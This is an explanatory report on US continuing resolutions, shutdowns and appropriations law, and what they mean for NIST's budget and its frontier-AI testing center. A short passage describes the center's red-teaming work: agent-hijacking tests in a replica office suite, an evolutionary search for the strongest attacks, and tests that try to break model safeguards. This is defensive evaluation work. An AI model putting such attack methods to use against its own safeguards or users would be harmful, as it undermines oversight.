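# Continuing Resolutions, Government Shutdowns and Federal Technical Testing in the United States

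## How Congress funds testing agencies, and how the funding is interrupted

Federal agencies in the United States measure, calibrate and evaluate things other people depend on, from laboratory instruments to cars and, more recently, AI models. Congress funds most of this work one year at a time and usually approves the money after the budget year has begun. Until the regular budget passes, agencies run on a temporary law called a continuing resolution (CR). If Congress has passed neither, most of the work has to stop. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's small center for testing AI, has begun each of its last four budget years without a regular budget.

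### Budget years and budget laws

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on October 1, 2026. Congress is supposed to pass 12 regular appropriations bills before the fiscal year starts. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit money from the Treasury for stated purposes. Each commitment, such as placing an order or signing a contract, is called an obligation. NIST's appropriation comes in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, which also funds NASA. The White House budget office then releases the money in portions, a step called apportionment.

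An authorization is a different kind of law. It creates a program, or caps what Congress may later give it, but provides no money. It is easy to confuse with an appropriation because authorizing bills often contain large dollar figures. The annual defense policy bill is the best-known example. Even if Congress passed it on time, the Pentagon would still have to send staff home if no appropriation or CR were in force. Likewise, a bill that authorizes a sum for AI testing pays for no tests until an appropriation follows.

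An agency that depends on annual appropriations is always in one of three states: it has a full-year appropriation, it is operating under a continuing resolution, or its funding has lapsed. With a full-year appropriation, it knows its total funding and can plan through September 30.

Under a continuing resolution (CR), an agency may keep spending until a set date, usually at the previous year's level. Most CRs don't list a dollar figure for each program. Instead, they refer to an earlier appropriations act, and the annual amount in that act becomes the "rate for operations". The agency gets roughly the fraction of that amount that matches the fraction of the year the CR covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) explains the restrictions on this money as a way for Congress to keep its final decisions open.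 The main restriction is a ban on "new starts", projects that had no funding the year before. Congress can write in an exception, which budget staff call an anomaly, for a named activity. Sometimes Congress gives up on the regular bill and passes a full-year CR, which runs to September 30. The agency then knows how long its money will last, but funding mostly stays at the old levels.

The third state is a lapse in appropriations, or shutdown, when neither a regular appropriations act nor a continuing resolution is in force. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend without an appropriation, so they furlough most staff and keep a smaller group working, mainly to protect life or property. Under a 2019 law, both groups receive their pay after the lapse ends.

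These states describe new annual money, and an agency may have other money. Some appropriations stay available for more than one year. *Defense Budget* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, notes that activities with such funding can continue through a lapse for as long as the funding lasts. A program with a carryover balance, meaning money from an earlier year that it may still legally commit, is therefore less affected by an interruption in new funding than the dates alone suggest.

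### What NIST and its AI center do

Car safety is a familiar example of federal testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies in the seats, and government researchers analyze and publish the data and use it to set national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, contrasts this with AI testing. AI companies share their models by voluntary agreement, and the government has not explained how it will monitor the safety promises they made in September 2026.

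NIST specializes in measurement itself and does relatively little work of the crash-test kind. *NIST's Alignment with Administration Priorities* (Szakal and Sunder, 2025) traces that role to the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress fix the standard of weights and measures. NIST has five laboratories, for communications technology, engineering, information technology, materials and physical measurement, along with a neutron research center that outside scientists use. It calibrates other organizations' instruments, accredits testing laboratories and keeps official time. It also sells reference materials, which are samples measured carefully enough that laboratories can check their own equipment against them. Much of this is repeat business, and a factory may need an instrument recalibrated in November regardless of what Congress is doing.

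The AI center is younger and far smaller. According to ABC News, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its main task is to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time.

NIST (2026) described the testing in a March slide presentation. Automated evaluations measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. National security evaluations look for capabilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology that someone could misuse. The center also runs quick assessments of new Chinese models and tests how easily an attacker can take over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. For the agent tests, staff built a replica of the Google Workspace office suite and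 filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models. They also built a system that uses an evolutionary method to find the strongest attacks, because fixed tests often overstate how well models withstand an attacker who adapts.

The center's work depends on cooperation from other organizations. Agreements with frontier labs give it access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that testers may try to break the safeguards. Under other agreements, outside groups such as the independent evaluator METR and the research institute RAND provide private test sets. The center also chairs a taskforce on national security testing whose members include the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense (renamed the Department of War), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

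The taskforce's members are not all funded by the same bill, so some can lose their annual funding while others keep it. Homeland Security, one of the members, went without annual funding from February 14, 2026, until Congress renewed it on April 30. The center that chairs the taskforce had a full-year appropriation throughout that period.

### Three names and one parent agency

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed at NIST. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation. It directed the center to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified tests for security risks,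 assess foreign systems, and help with industry standards. It also said CAISI would "continue to operate within NIST".

The center got its third name in autumn 2026. On September 29 President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October 12 press reports were calling the center CAISSI. In December, Giella found that agencies had adopted "Super Intelligence" unevenly (2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the center's own page still links to a "CAISI" assessment of a Chinese model from the summer. The center's duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI"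 in place of "AI".

CAISSI appears to be part of NIST, although in November 2026 the AP described it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, which, read literally, would put it outside NIST and perhaps outside NIST's budget. The same article reports that the head of the center's "parent institute" is also its acting director. That person is Arvind Raman, whom the Senate had confirmed as NIST's director by early July (NIST, 2026). He became acting director of the center when its director, Chris Fall, left after three months. A Commerce spokesperson told Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, that Raman would "continue to oversee" the center, which implies that he already oversaw it as head of NIST.

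The center is part of NIST, which is part of Commerce, although the center's current page offers weak evidence to the contrary. The page leaves out the 2025 sentence about operating within NIST, and it mentions only "NIST staff" where Commerce had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner. Later evidence outweighs this. On November 24, about two weeks after the AP story, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft from "NIST CAISSI", with a number from NIST's own publication series.

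Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials gave the AP a milder account, in which the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources and concern staff and reporting lines. Neither describes a transfer of the center's budget, so whether CAISSI has money on a given day still depends on whether NIST does.

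### NIST's funding status, FY2024 to FY2027

The table gives NIST's status for every day from October 1, 2023, to the end of the current CR. The day a president signs a law counts toward the new law.

| Fiscal year | Dates | State | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | Oct 1, 2023 – Mar 8, 2024 | CRs | 160 |
| FY2024 | Mar 9 – Sep 30, 2024 | Full-year appropriation (P.L. 118-42) | 206 |
| FY2025 | Oct 1, 2024 – Mar 14, 2025 | CRs | 165 |
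| FY2025 | Mar 15 – Sep 30, 2025 | Full-year CR (P.L. 119-4) | 200 |
| FY2026 | Oct 1 – Nov 11, 2025 | Lapse | 42 |
| FY2026 | Nov 12, 2025 – Jan 22, 2026 | CR (P.L. 119-37) | 72 |
| FY2026 | Jan 23 – Sep 30, 2026 | Full-year appropriation (P.L. 119-74) | 251 |
| FY2027 | Oct 1 – Dec 11, 2026 | CR | 72 |

Of these 1,168 days, NIST had a regular full-year appropriation on 457, or 39 percent. It spent 469 days under short-term CRs and 200 under the full-year CR. The shutdown, when funding lapsed, took up the other 42 days, less than 4 percent of the total.

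The longest stretch without a regular appropriation ran from October 1, 2024, to January 22, 2026, which is 479 days. Congress based the full-year CR of March 2025 on FY2024 levels, with some exceptions, and based the CR of November 2025 on the full-year CR. So for most purposes, NIST was still working in January 2026 from figures that Congress had settled in March 2024. Such an old budget is a nuisance for a laboratory with steady work, but a bigger problem in frontier AI, where a model can be out of date within months.

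The 2025 lapse shows how funding is interrupted. By October 1, neither chamber had passed more than three of the 12 regular appropriations bills. The House had passed a continuing resolution on September 19 by 217 to 212, but most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, procedural votes to take up the resolution failed 12 times between October 1 and November 4. An amended version passed the Senate 60 to 40 on November 10 and the House two days later, and the president signed it that night. Press reports usually say the shutdown lasted 43 days because they include November 12, the day the president signed the bill. The Congressional Research Service counts only through November 11, for a total of 42 days.

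The November law applied retroactively to October 1, so the 42-day lapse did not in itself reduce NIST's funding for the year. However, the full-year law did not come until the 115th day of FY2026, which left NIST 251 days to use a 12-month appropriation.

Some government shutdowns do not affect NIST. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, counts two shutdowns in early 2026. A short one ended on February 3, after Congress had failed to pass six of the 12 appropriations bills, and a long one affected Homeland Security. Commerce already had its full-year funding law by then, so NIST stayed open during both. A manager who wants to know whether a NIST program will close therefore needs to follow the Commerce, Justice and Science bill.

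### How common late budgets are

According to GAO's *Federal Budget* (2022), Congress had passed at least one continuing resolution (CR) in all but 3 of the previous 46 fiscal years. From FY2010 through FY2022 it passed 47 CRs, which lasted from 1 to 176 days.

GAO's newer count, in the January 2026 defense report, covers only the Defense Department, which operated under a CR in all but 4 of the 49 fiscal years from FY1977 through FY2025. The exceptions were FY1989, FY1995, FY1997 and FY2019. Counts for other departments can differ. In FY2019, Congress passed the defense bill on time but left others unfinished, and Commerce was among the departments that shut down that winter. For the government as a whole, the last year without any CR was FY1997.

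The defense report is also the better source on how long agencies wait for full-year funding. GAO found that 49 CRs affected Defense from FY2011 through FY2025, more than three a year, and that Defense spent an average of about 123 days a year under them. In 9 of those 15 years, it spent more than three months under CRs. NIST's 160 days in FY2024 and 165 in FY2025 (excluding the full-year CR) were above that average. Its 72 days in FY2026 look short only because the funding lapse took up the first six weeks of the year.

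At the rate in GAO's government-wide count, only about one year in 15 has an October without a CR, so NIST staff have good reason to expect one each year. It is much harder to predict how long the CR will last or whether a lapse will interrupt it.

### The December 11, 2026 deadline

Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reports that leaders of both parties decided in July to write a CR for FY2027 early, to avoid another shutdown like the last one. The House passed a version on July 21, narrowly and mostly on party lines. The Senate moved the end date from December 4 to December 11 and passed the amended CR by 90 to 6. The House accepted it by 370 to 48 on September 1, a month before the fiscal year began, which is very early for a CR. By then the House had passed only three of the regular appropriations bills, and the Senate's appropriations committee had sent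 none to the floor. The early CR avoided a shutdown in October and postponed the dispute over funding until after the midterm elections of November 3.

By November 20, Democrats were debating whether to use the next funding bill to cut off money for the war with Iran, according to Reed (2026) in *Iran war funding fight raises threat of December government shutdown*. Two weeks later, the dispute over war funding was still the biggest obstacle to a deal, and Henderson (2026) reported in *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said negotiators had to release a text over the weekend of December 5.

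As of Monday, December 7, nothing had passed. Political Wire's *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that the Senate was preparing to combine a CR with the defense policy bill and other legislation, with a first procedural vote due that day. House Republican leaders wanted to pass a CR by itself that week and the rest later. Both chambers were considering another CR, and hardly anyone was talking about finishing the regular bills. Trapnell reports that the administration suggested a new end date of March 31, while some Democrats preferred February.

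If no law is in place by the end of Friday, December 11, NIST's annual appropriations will lapse on Saturday, for the second time in 15 months. If Congress doesn't agree on full-year funding until March 31, NIST will have spent 182 days, half of FY2027, under a CR before it learns its budget. CAISSI's draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do is open for comment until February 22, so either a December lapse or a CR through March would overlap with that work.

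## Working out how much NIST can spend on AI testing

Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million for FY2026 and intended at most $10 million of it, about half of one percent, for CAISI, the center that tests frontier models. Several other spending figures fall between these two and are easy to mistake for the testing budget.

| FY2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| NIST's total appropriation | 1,847.1 |
| minus earmarks for outside projects | 663.2 |
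| minus industry programs | 212.0 |
| minus building repair and maintenance | 128.0 |
| NIST's own research (the STRS account without earmarks) | 843.9 |
| of which all AI work | 56.0 |
| of which CAISSI | up to 10.0 |

### Taking out the earmarks

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a March presentation by two NIST officials, compares three years of the agency's appropriations. The total rose from $1,156.9 million in FY2025 to $1,847.1 million in FY2026, an increase of $690.2 million, or 60 percent. Earmarks, sums that Congress directs to named outside projects, rose from zero to $663.2 million and made up 96 percent of the increase.

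Of those earmarks, $405.3 million is in Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), the account that pays for NIST's laboratories and AI work. The other $257.9 million is in the construction account. Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement* lists building projects that include a biomedical research center at Hood College and a design hub at the Maryland Institute College of Art. NIST can't use the money for these projects to test AI models.

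Without earmarks, NIST's budget grew by about $27 million in the year when it appeared to grow by 60 percent. Funding for building repair and maintenance rose by $40.2 million, funding for industry programs stayed the same, and funding for research at NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

The drop in NIST's total a year earlier, from $1,460 million in FY2024 to $1,157 million in FY2025, was just as misleading. The full-year CR kept most accounts in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill at their FY2024 level (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but it funded no earmarked projects there, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The $303 million NIST lost was money it would have passed on to others, and funding for each of its own programs stayed the same.

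The next table separates the two kinds of money. It also includes the President's request and the House bill for FY2027, for which Gates and Szakal published figures in June.

| $ million | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 857 | 857 | 844 | 729 | 725 |
| Industry programs | 212 | 212 | 212 | 37 | 212 |
| Building repair and maintenance | 88 | 88 | 128 | 88 | 88 |
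| Total without earmarks | 1,157 | 1,157 | 1,184 | 854 | 1,025 |
| Earmarks | 303 | 0 | 663 | 0 | 275 |
| Total | 1,460 | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 |

Official summaries often use the larger figures. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the FY2026 bill presented $1.25 billion as money for research advances in fields such as AI and quantum science, although almost a third of it was earmarks.

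### Allowing for prices and pay

The research line fell from $857.2 million in FY2024 to $843.9 million in FY2026, a cut of 1.5 percent before inflation. The GDP price index, a broad measure of prices across the economy, is a common way to correct for inflation. If the index rose by 2.5 percent a year, NIST would have needed about $901 million in FY2026 to buy as much as it could in FY2024, which makes the real cut about 6 percent. The real cut would be about 5 percent with inflation of 2 percent a year, and about 7 percent with inflation of 3 percent.

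Using actual federal pay raises hardly changes the estimate of the real cut. Federal civilian pay rose by an average of 5.2 percent in January 2024, 2 percent in January 2025 and 1 percent in January 2026. Because the 2024 raise covered only nine months of FY2024, the same staff cost about 4 percent more in FY2026 than in FY2024. Pay and benefits made up 55 percent of FY2025 spending in the group of NIST programs that includes AI, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. If that share holds for all NIST research, and other costs rose by 2.5 percent a year, the real cut is just under 6 percent.

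NIST calculated that its STRS programs would need $14.3 million more in FY2027 to continue unchanged, even though the President's request assumes no pay raise for 2027. The biggest items were $5.6 million for the Commerce Department's shared services, $3.9 million for health insurance and $3.7 million for general price increases. The remaining cost of the 2026 pay raise was only $1.3 million.

AI funding did better than funding for most of NIST's research. In March, Gates and Szakal said that NIST would protect critical and emerging technologies, communications, cybersecurity and measurement services, and spread the cut across everything else. AI is one of the critical and emerging technologies, and its funding rose from $51 million in FY2025 to $56 million in FY2026.

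### The $55 million and the $10 million

Congress gave its directions for AI spending in the joint explanatory statement, which the appropriations committees publish with the final bill. As quoted by Federal Budget IQ, the statement directs NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, and provides "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the center.

The $10 million is part of the $55 million. NIST's figures support this reading, since its AI line for FY2026 is $56 million with the center included. Most of the rest pays for other AI work at NIST, including research on measurement, guidelines and standards. Much of this work is in the Information Technology Laboratory, which NIST lists as a separate AI program from the center. It may well help people test models, but it is different from getting access to an unreleased frontier model and trying to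 break its safeguards.

Some published accounts confuse these amounts. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, has a headline that makes $55 million look like the budget for AI safety, though the article gives $10 million to the center and $45 million to other AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote that the bill provided "up to $55 million" for NIST's AI work, but the bill sets that amount as a minimum. A coalition letter that ARI signed in April (ARI 2026) gives the correct split. A report that lists the center's budget as $55 million overstates it by at least a factor of five.

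Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research, but it didn't guarantee the center a budget. The center can receive "up to $10,000,000", so NIST could give it $6 million, or nothing if the full $55 million went to other AI research. Because NIST is now working under a CR, it can commit only part of a year's money at a time.

Granted AI reports that the center had the same $10 million in FY2024 and FY2025. If so, its allocation has been flat for three years, and inflation of 2.5 percent a year would have reduced its purchasing power by about 5 percent.

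### Whether NIST has to follow the statement

The appropriations act gives NIST's laboratories a lump sum. The amounts for AI and the center appear only in the explanatory statement, which is not law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the leading case on this arrangement, the Supreme Court held unanimously that an agency may decide how to divide a lump sum among the purposes the law allows, and that committee reports create no legal duty to spend it in a particular way. The Indian Health Service had ended a program for disabled children in the Southwest that it had been paying for out of a lump sum. Committee reports had mentioned the program, but Congress had never appropriated money specifically for it.

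The committees' wording is consistent with this. In a statement for another part of the FY2026 budget, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), they describe the statement as an indication of "Congressional intent". An agency that goes against that intent hasn't necessarily broken the law. A direction becomes binding if Congress writes it into the act, or if the act requires agencies to follow the statement.

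In practice, agencies usually comply, because the same committees write next year's budget. According to Federal Budget IQ, the conditions attached to the FY2026 bill require agencies to follow the directions in the act and the statement, and to send the committees a spending plan within 45 days. Agencies also need the committees' approval before they cut a listed program or reprogram its money (move it to another purpose within the same account).

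The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, written for a different FY2027 bill, shows how such controls work. It treats anything with its own dollar amount, in the act or in the accompanying reports, as a separate program for purposes of the budget-control law. The agency's spending plan then becomes the baseline for judging any later transfer. People outside the appropriations committees also rely on these statements. The House Science Committee (2026) used an explanatory statement as the source for the White House science office's "enacted" funding figures in a July budget hearing.

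The $10 million is a strong expectation, but NIST's leaders have some room to depart from it. They could give the center less without going against the statement. Giving it much more would exceed the stated maximum and might require the committees' approval, but the lump sum is large enough to cover it. Another $10 million would be 1.2 percent of NIST's own research money. It would have to come from other laboratories that have already taken a real cut, so there is good reason to expect resistance.

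### Money left from the year before

NIST also had a carryover balance to add to its FY2026 appropriation. It ended FY2025 with $81 million uncommitted in its STRS account, up from $51.2 million a year before.

AI accounted for a large share of the STRS carryover. In FY2025 the AI program committed only $38.2 million, or 75 percent, of its $51 million appropriation. For FY2026 it planned to commit $70 million, $14 million more than its appropriation. That $14 million is 17 percent of the carryover, although AI had only 6 percent of the research appropriation in FY2025.

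The appropriation alone would therefore have overstated NIST's AI spending in FY2025 and understated its planned spending for FY2026. NIST also had more money for AI work in FY2025 than it managed to commit, which suggests that a lack of money was not the main constraint. Late funding and staff losses may both have contributed to the underspending, but the size of the appropriation would not reflect either.

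The AI carryover is a limited guide to how much NIST can spend on frontier testing. NIST's submission doesn't divide it between the center and the laboratories, so the center's share could be most of it or very little. And NIST can spend the balance only once, so the money might pay for a contract or some equipment, but it is a poor basis for hiring someone whose salary will continue the next year.

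### What the FY2027 proposals would give the center

The President's request would cut NIST's own research by $114.7 million, or 14 percent, but expand the center. AI is the only research area with a program increase. AI's budget would rise to $73 million, while quantum science would lose $29.5 million and basic measurement research $52.9 million.

NIST put the center's existing base at $11 million and asked for $16 million more, for a total of $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of US and foreign models, and about $5 million for research and published evaluations. The plan includes 34 new positions, but salaries and benefits would account for only about $5.1 million, less than a third of the new money. The rest would go to research contracts, outside services, equipment and other costs.

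The $11 million base is slightly above the $10 million maximum, most likely because NIST had already added the $0.9 million it calculated for rising costs across its AI work. That would also explain the $28 million total that Gates and Szakal gave in June. They added the full $17 million increase in the AI line, which includes those rising costs, to a base that may have already included them. The $27 million in the formal submission is the safer figure.

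NIST proposed to measure results by counting published reports on frontier models. It expected eight in FY2027 with the extra money and four without it. This measure is crude, since a report might cover anything from a quick check of a single model to months of work. It also misses any testing that stays private. In November, ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

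Press coverage of the request mostly concerned NIST's total budget. MeriTalk reported a cut of $993 million. Two thirds of that came from FY2026 earmarks ending, and another $175 million came from eliminating a program that helps small manufacturers. The total doesn't show that the administration also wanted to more than double the budget for testing frontier AI.

The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), on May 15. The bill would give NIST $446 million more than the President requested, but the difference is in earmarks and the manufacturing program. NIST's own research would get $725.4 million, slightly less than in the request. Committee Democrats described this as a cut of $119 million from FY2026. To raise the center's funding to $27 million under the House bill, NIST would therefore have to cut its other laboratories about as deeply as the President proposed.

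The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI as one of several fields the money should support, but doesn't mention the center. The introduction to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* is similarly general. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the Senate kept most civilian research accounts close to their FY2026 levels. That is true for NIST only if earmarks are excluded, since $1.1 billion is fairly close to the FY2026 figure of $1,184 million without earmarks but far below the total with them.

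| FY2027 proposal | NIST total | NIST's own research | The center |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request | $853.9 million | $729.2 million | $27 million |
| House bill | $1,299.8 million | $725.4 million | No separate amount in NIST's summary of the bill |
| Senate bill | $1.1 billion | No separate amount in the committee's summary | No amount in the committee's summary |

The totals in this table matter less for the center than any directions in House Report 119-652, which accompanies the House bill, and in the NIST part of the Senate statement. If Congress passes a final bill, its joint statement will probably set the center's amount, as the FY2026 statement did. Readers should check whether that amount is a minimum or a maximum, and whether it comes out of a larger sum for AI.

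Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Both figures are authorizations, which do not themselves provide money.

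NIST has asked for a large AI increase before. For FY2025, NIST (2024) requested an additional $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards. Congress passed the full-year CR instead, and the research line stayed at $857.2 million. A manager planning for FY2027 would be wise to plan around the $10 million and treat the $27 million as a possibility.

### The comparison with Britain

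The AP estimates that the center gets about an eighth as much as its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. That is more than the $56 million NIST has for all its AI work. Even with the President's increase, the center would have about a third as much as the British institute.

The two organizations' budgets are an imperfect measure of how much each one tests. Outside groups provide some of the American center's private test sets, and other agencies on its taskforce have their own staff and money, none of which is counted in the $10 million. The center's spending in FY2026 could also be well above its allocation for the year if it received much of the $14 million in unspent AI money that was carried over.

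Still, making up a gap of about $70 million a year would take a lot of outside help. It is harder to say how much of that gap Congress should close. Obernolte told the House committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed, and that the right amount should be clearer when his bill was ready for a floor vote.

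## Running a testing program under a continuing resolution

The center's $10 million is for a full year, but NIST so far has less than a fifth of a year's money, under a CR that began on October 1, 2026, and expires on December 11. The law limits how fast NIST can spend and what it can start, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) controls the release of the money. A proportional share of the $10 million for the CR's 72 days is about $1.97 million. NIST could spend more than that on testing, because OMB applies its limit to the whole research account.

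### Last year's rate, in portions

Section 101 of the CR funds projects and activities that agencies carried out in FY2026, at the rate and under the conditions set by the FY2026 appropriations acts. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the Senate's text, which the House accepted unamended on September 1, so these terms became law. NIST's rate and conditions come from the Commerce, Justice and Science act of January 2026.

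OMB's *Section 123—Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025), a chapter of the government's budget manual, explains how an annual rate becomes money that an agency can use. The agency takes the full-year amount for an account, subtracts any cancellations that recur each year, adjusts for transfers that the law requires, and applies any across-the-board change in the CR. OMB then usually releases this much:

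amount released = annual rate × days the CR covers ÷ 365

Most agencies don't have to apply for their share of funding under a continuing resolution. For October 1 through December 20, 2024, OMB's director released the shares automatically in a bulletin to all departments, *Apportionment of the Continuing Resolution(s) for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024).

The current CR covers 72 days, or 19.73 percent of the year. A second CR from December 12 to March 31 would cover another 110 days, or 30.14 percent. OMB rounds each percentage separately before adding them, for a total of 49.87 percent. The table below uses February 28 as the February end date that some Democrats prefer.

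| CR ends | Days from October 1 | Share of the year | Center, at $10 million a year | NIST's own research, at $843.9 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 11 | 72 | 19.73% | $1.97 million | $166.5 million |
| February 28 | 151 | 41.37% | $4.14 million | $349.1 million |
| March 31 | 182 | 49.87% | $4.99 million | $420.9 million |

The center's figures are for planning, and NIST could legally exceed them. OMB calculates the share for each Treasury account as a whole and does not require an agency to divide every program in the account the same way. NIST could let the center commit $3 million by December 11 if its laboratories committed correspondingly less and the account stayed within its total. That total includes a share of last year's earmarks, calculated by the same formula at roughly $80 million for the 72 days. NIST can't treat that as spare money for testing, because any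 earmarks written into the FY2026 act remain in force during the CR.

What NIST spends now will count against its full-year appropriation, which could be smaller than last year's. Both the President's request and the House bill would give NIST's own research less than $730 million. If NIST spent its full share through March 31 and Congress then passed the House figure of $725.4 million, about $304 million would remain for the last 183 days, and daily spending would have to fall by 28 percent. OMB tells agencies in that position to cancel orders, return purchases for refunds and cancel grants. NIST's leaders therefore have good reason to spend less than the CR allows.

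The center has the opposite problem. If a full-year appropriation on April 1 gave it the $27 million in the President's request, it would have about $22 million for the second half of the year, more than four times what it had for the first half. It would not have to spend everything by September 30, because money in NIST's research account doesn't expire. But the tests it had postponed during the winter would be late, and by April the labs might have replaced the models it had planned to test.

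Even a full-year appropriation may not end the rationing. The President signed NIST's FY2026 appropriation into law on January 23, 2026. On March 6, OMB (2026) released another 15 days' worth to NIST's research account, and in a March 20 letter, OMB (2026) extended the release to April 10, 11 weeks after the signing. OMB normally releases money in proportional shares like these until it approves an agency's first full-year spending request. For at least part of the spring, NIST could therefore use its money only a few weeks at a time, even though it had known its annual total since January.

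### What counts as a new start

Section 104 bars civilian agencies from using CR money to start or resume a project or activity for which no funds or other authority were available in FY2026. OMB does not consider work a new start if the agency had authority to do it the previous year but didn't.

So a manager can ask whether NIST could lawfully have paid for the work in September 2026. For most AI testing, the answer is yes, because NIST's research appropriation is a lump sum and the specific amounts for AI appear only in a statement that isn't law. If Congress had given the center its own line in the act, with a list of the risks it could test for, the answer would more often be no.

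The Defense Department has much less room under section 102. A "project" there can be a single subprogram within one line of the research budget, so past funding for AI research in general is not enough to start a new one. Defense also may not raise production above the rate that FY2026 funds sustained, a limit that section 104 does not contain. Congress reviews defense purchases and research line by line, and section 102 preserves that control while the year's decisions are pending. If the center belonged to the Pentagon and had its own budget line, it would probably have to wait for full-year funding before adding a subprogram for a new kind of test. This difference could delay the center's joint work with Defense, which belongs to its taskforce on national security testing.

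Five cases show how the civilian rule applies to AI testing.

Testing a new model under an existing agreement is not a new start. The center tested frontier models throughout FY2026, and each was new at the time. If every release counted as a separate project, the CR would stop the program. The center needs only enough money for staff time and computing.

The center's national security tests have covered cyberattack, chemistry and biology. Adding radiological weapons would probably not be a new start, because Congress gave NIST money in FY2026 for AI research and measurement science in general, and a test of what a model knows about radiological material fits that description. A small trial by existing staff would still be easier to defend than a new team with its own budget, which would look more like a new program and would probably require NIST to notify Congress.

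When a civilian agency wants to expand existing work under a CR, the obstacle is usually the funding rate. Without the increase it requested, NIST expects the center to publish four reports on frontier models in FY2027. Writing a fifth under a CR would not be a new start, but the CR provides no extra money, so NIST would have to fund the report from within the account.

The most difficult case is the new center proposed in H.R. 9363, the authorization bill that the House Science Committee approved in June. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days of enactment. The center would make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign systems, and help NIST's laboratories with standards. It could publish its evaluations but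 would not have to, and it would have no power to regulate.

If the bill became law during a CR, NIST could continue its FY2026 work under the new center's name, but it is doubtful whether it could take on new duties. Classified evaluations are the clearest example of a new duty, because the bill covers them while Commerce's 2025 instructions to the center mention only unclassified ones. The bill also calls for a formal definition of the AI systems it covers and a program of measurement research to support that definition, which are closer to NIST's existing work.

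In section 140 of the CR, Congress waived the new-start rule so that the Interior Department could take over the work of a small office that relocates Navajo and Hopi families. Congress wrote this waiver, whether or not it was required, just to move existing functions between offices, so NIST's lawyers might want one before the center takes on duties from a new statute. Congress could provide it in H.R. 9363 or in the next CR.

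Classified testing would need secure rooms and computers, and a new building for them would almost certainly be a new start unless NIST already had FY2026 money for the project. Construction money also comes from a different account, Construction of Research Facilities (CRF). The current CR contains several waivers for facilities, including two projects at the Nevada nuclear test site, a hoist at a nuclear waste plant in New Mexico, and military housing in San Antonio, but none for NIST. NIST might be able to equip a room it already has, if last year's money could have paid for the same work. Borrowing secure space from another member of the taskforce would probably be quicker.

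### Keeping commitments small

Work that passes the new-start test must still satisfy sections 109 and 110. Section 109 bars agencies from distributing most of a year's money at the start of the year, as some grant programs normally do, and from awarding grants that would limit Congress's later funding decisions. Section 110 applies to everything in the CR and requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" that keeps a project going.

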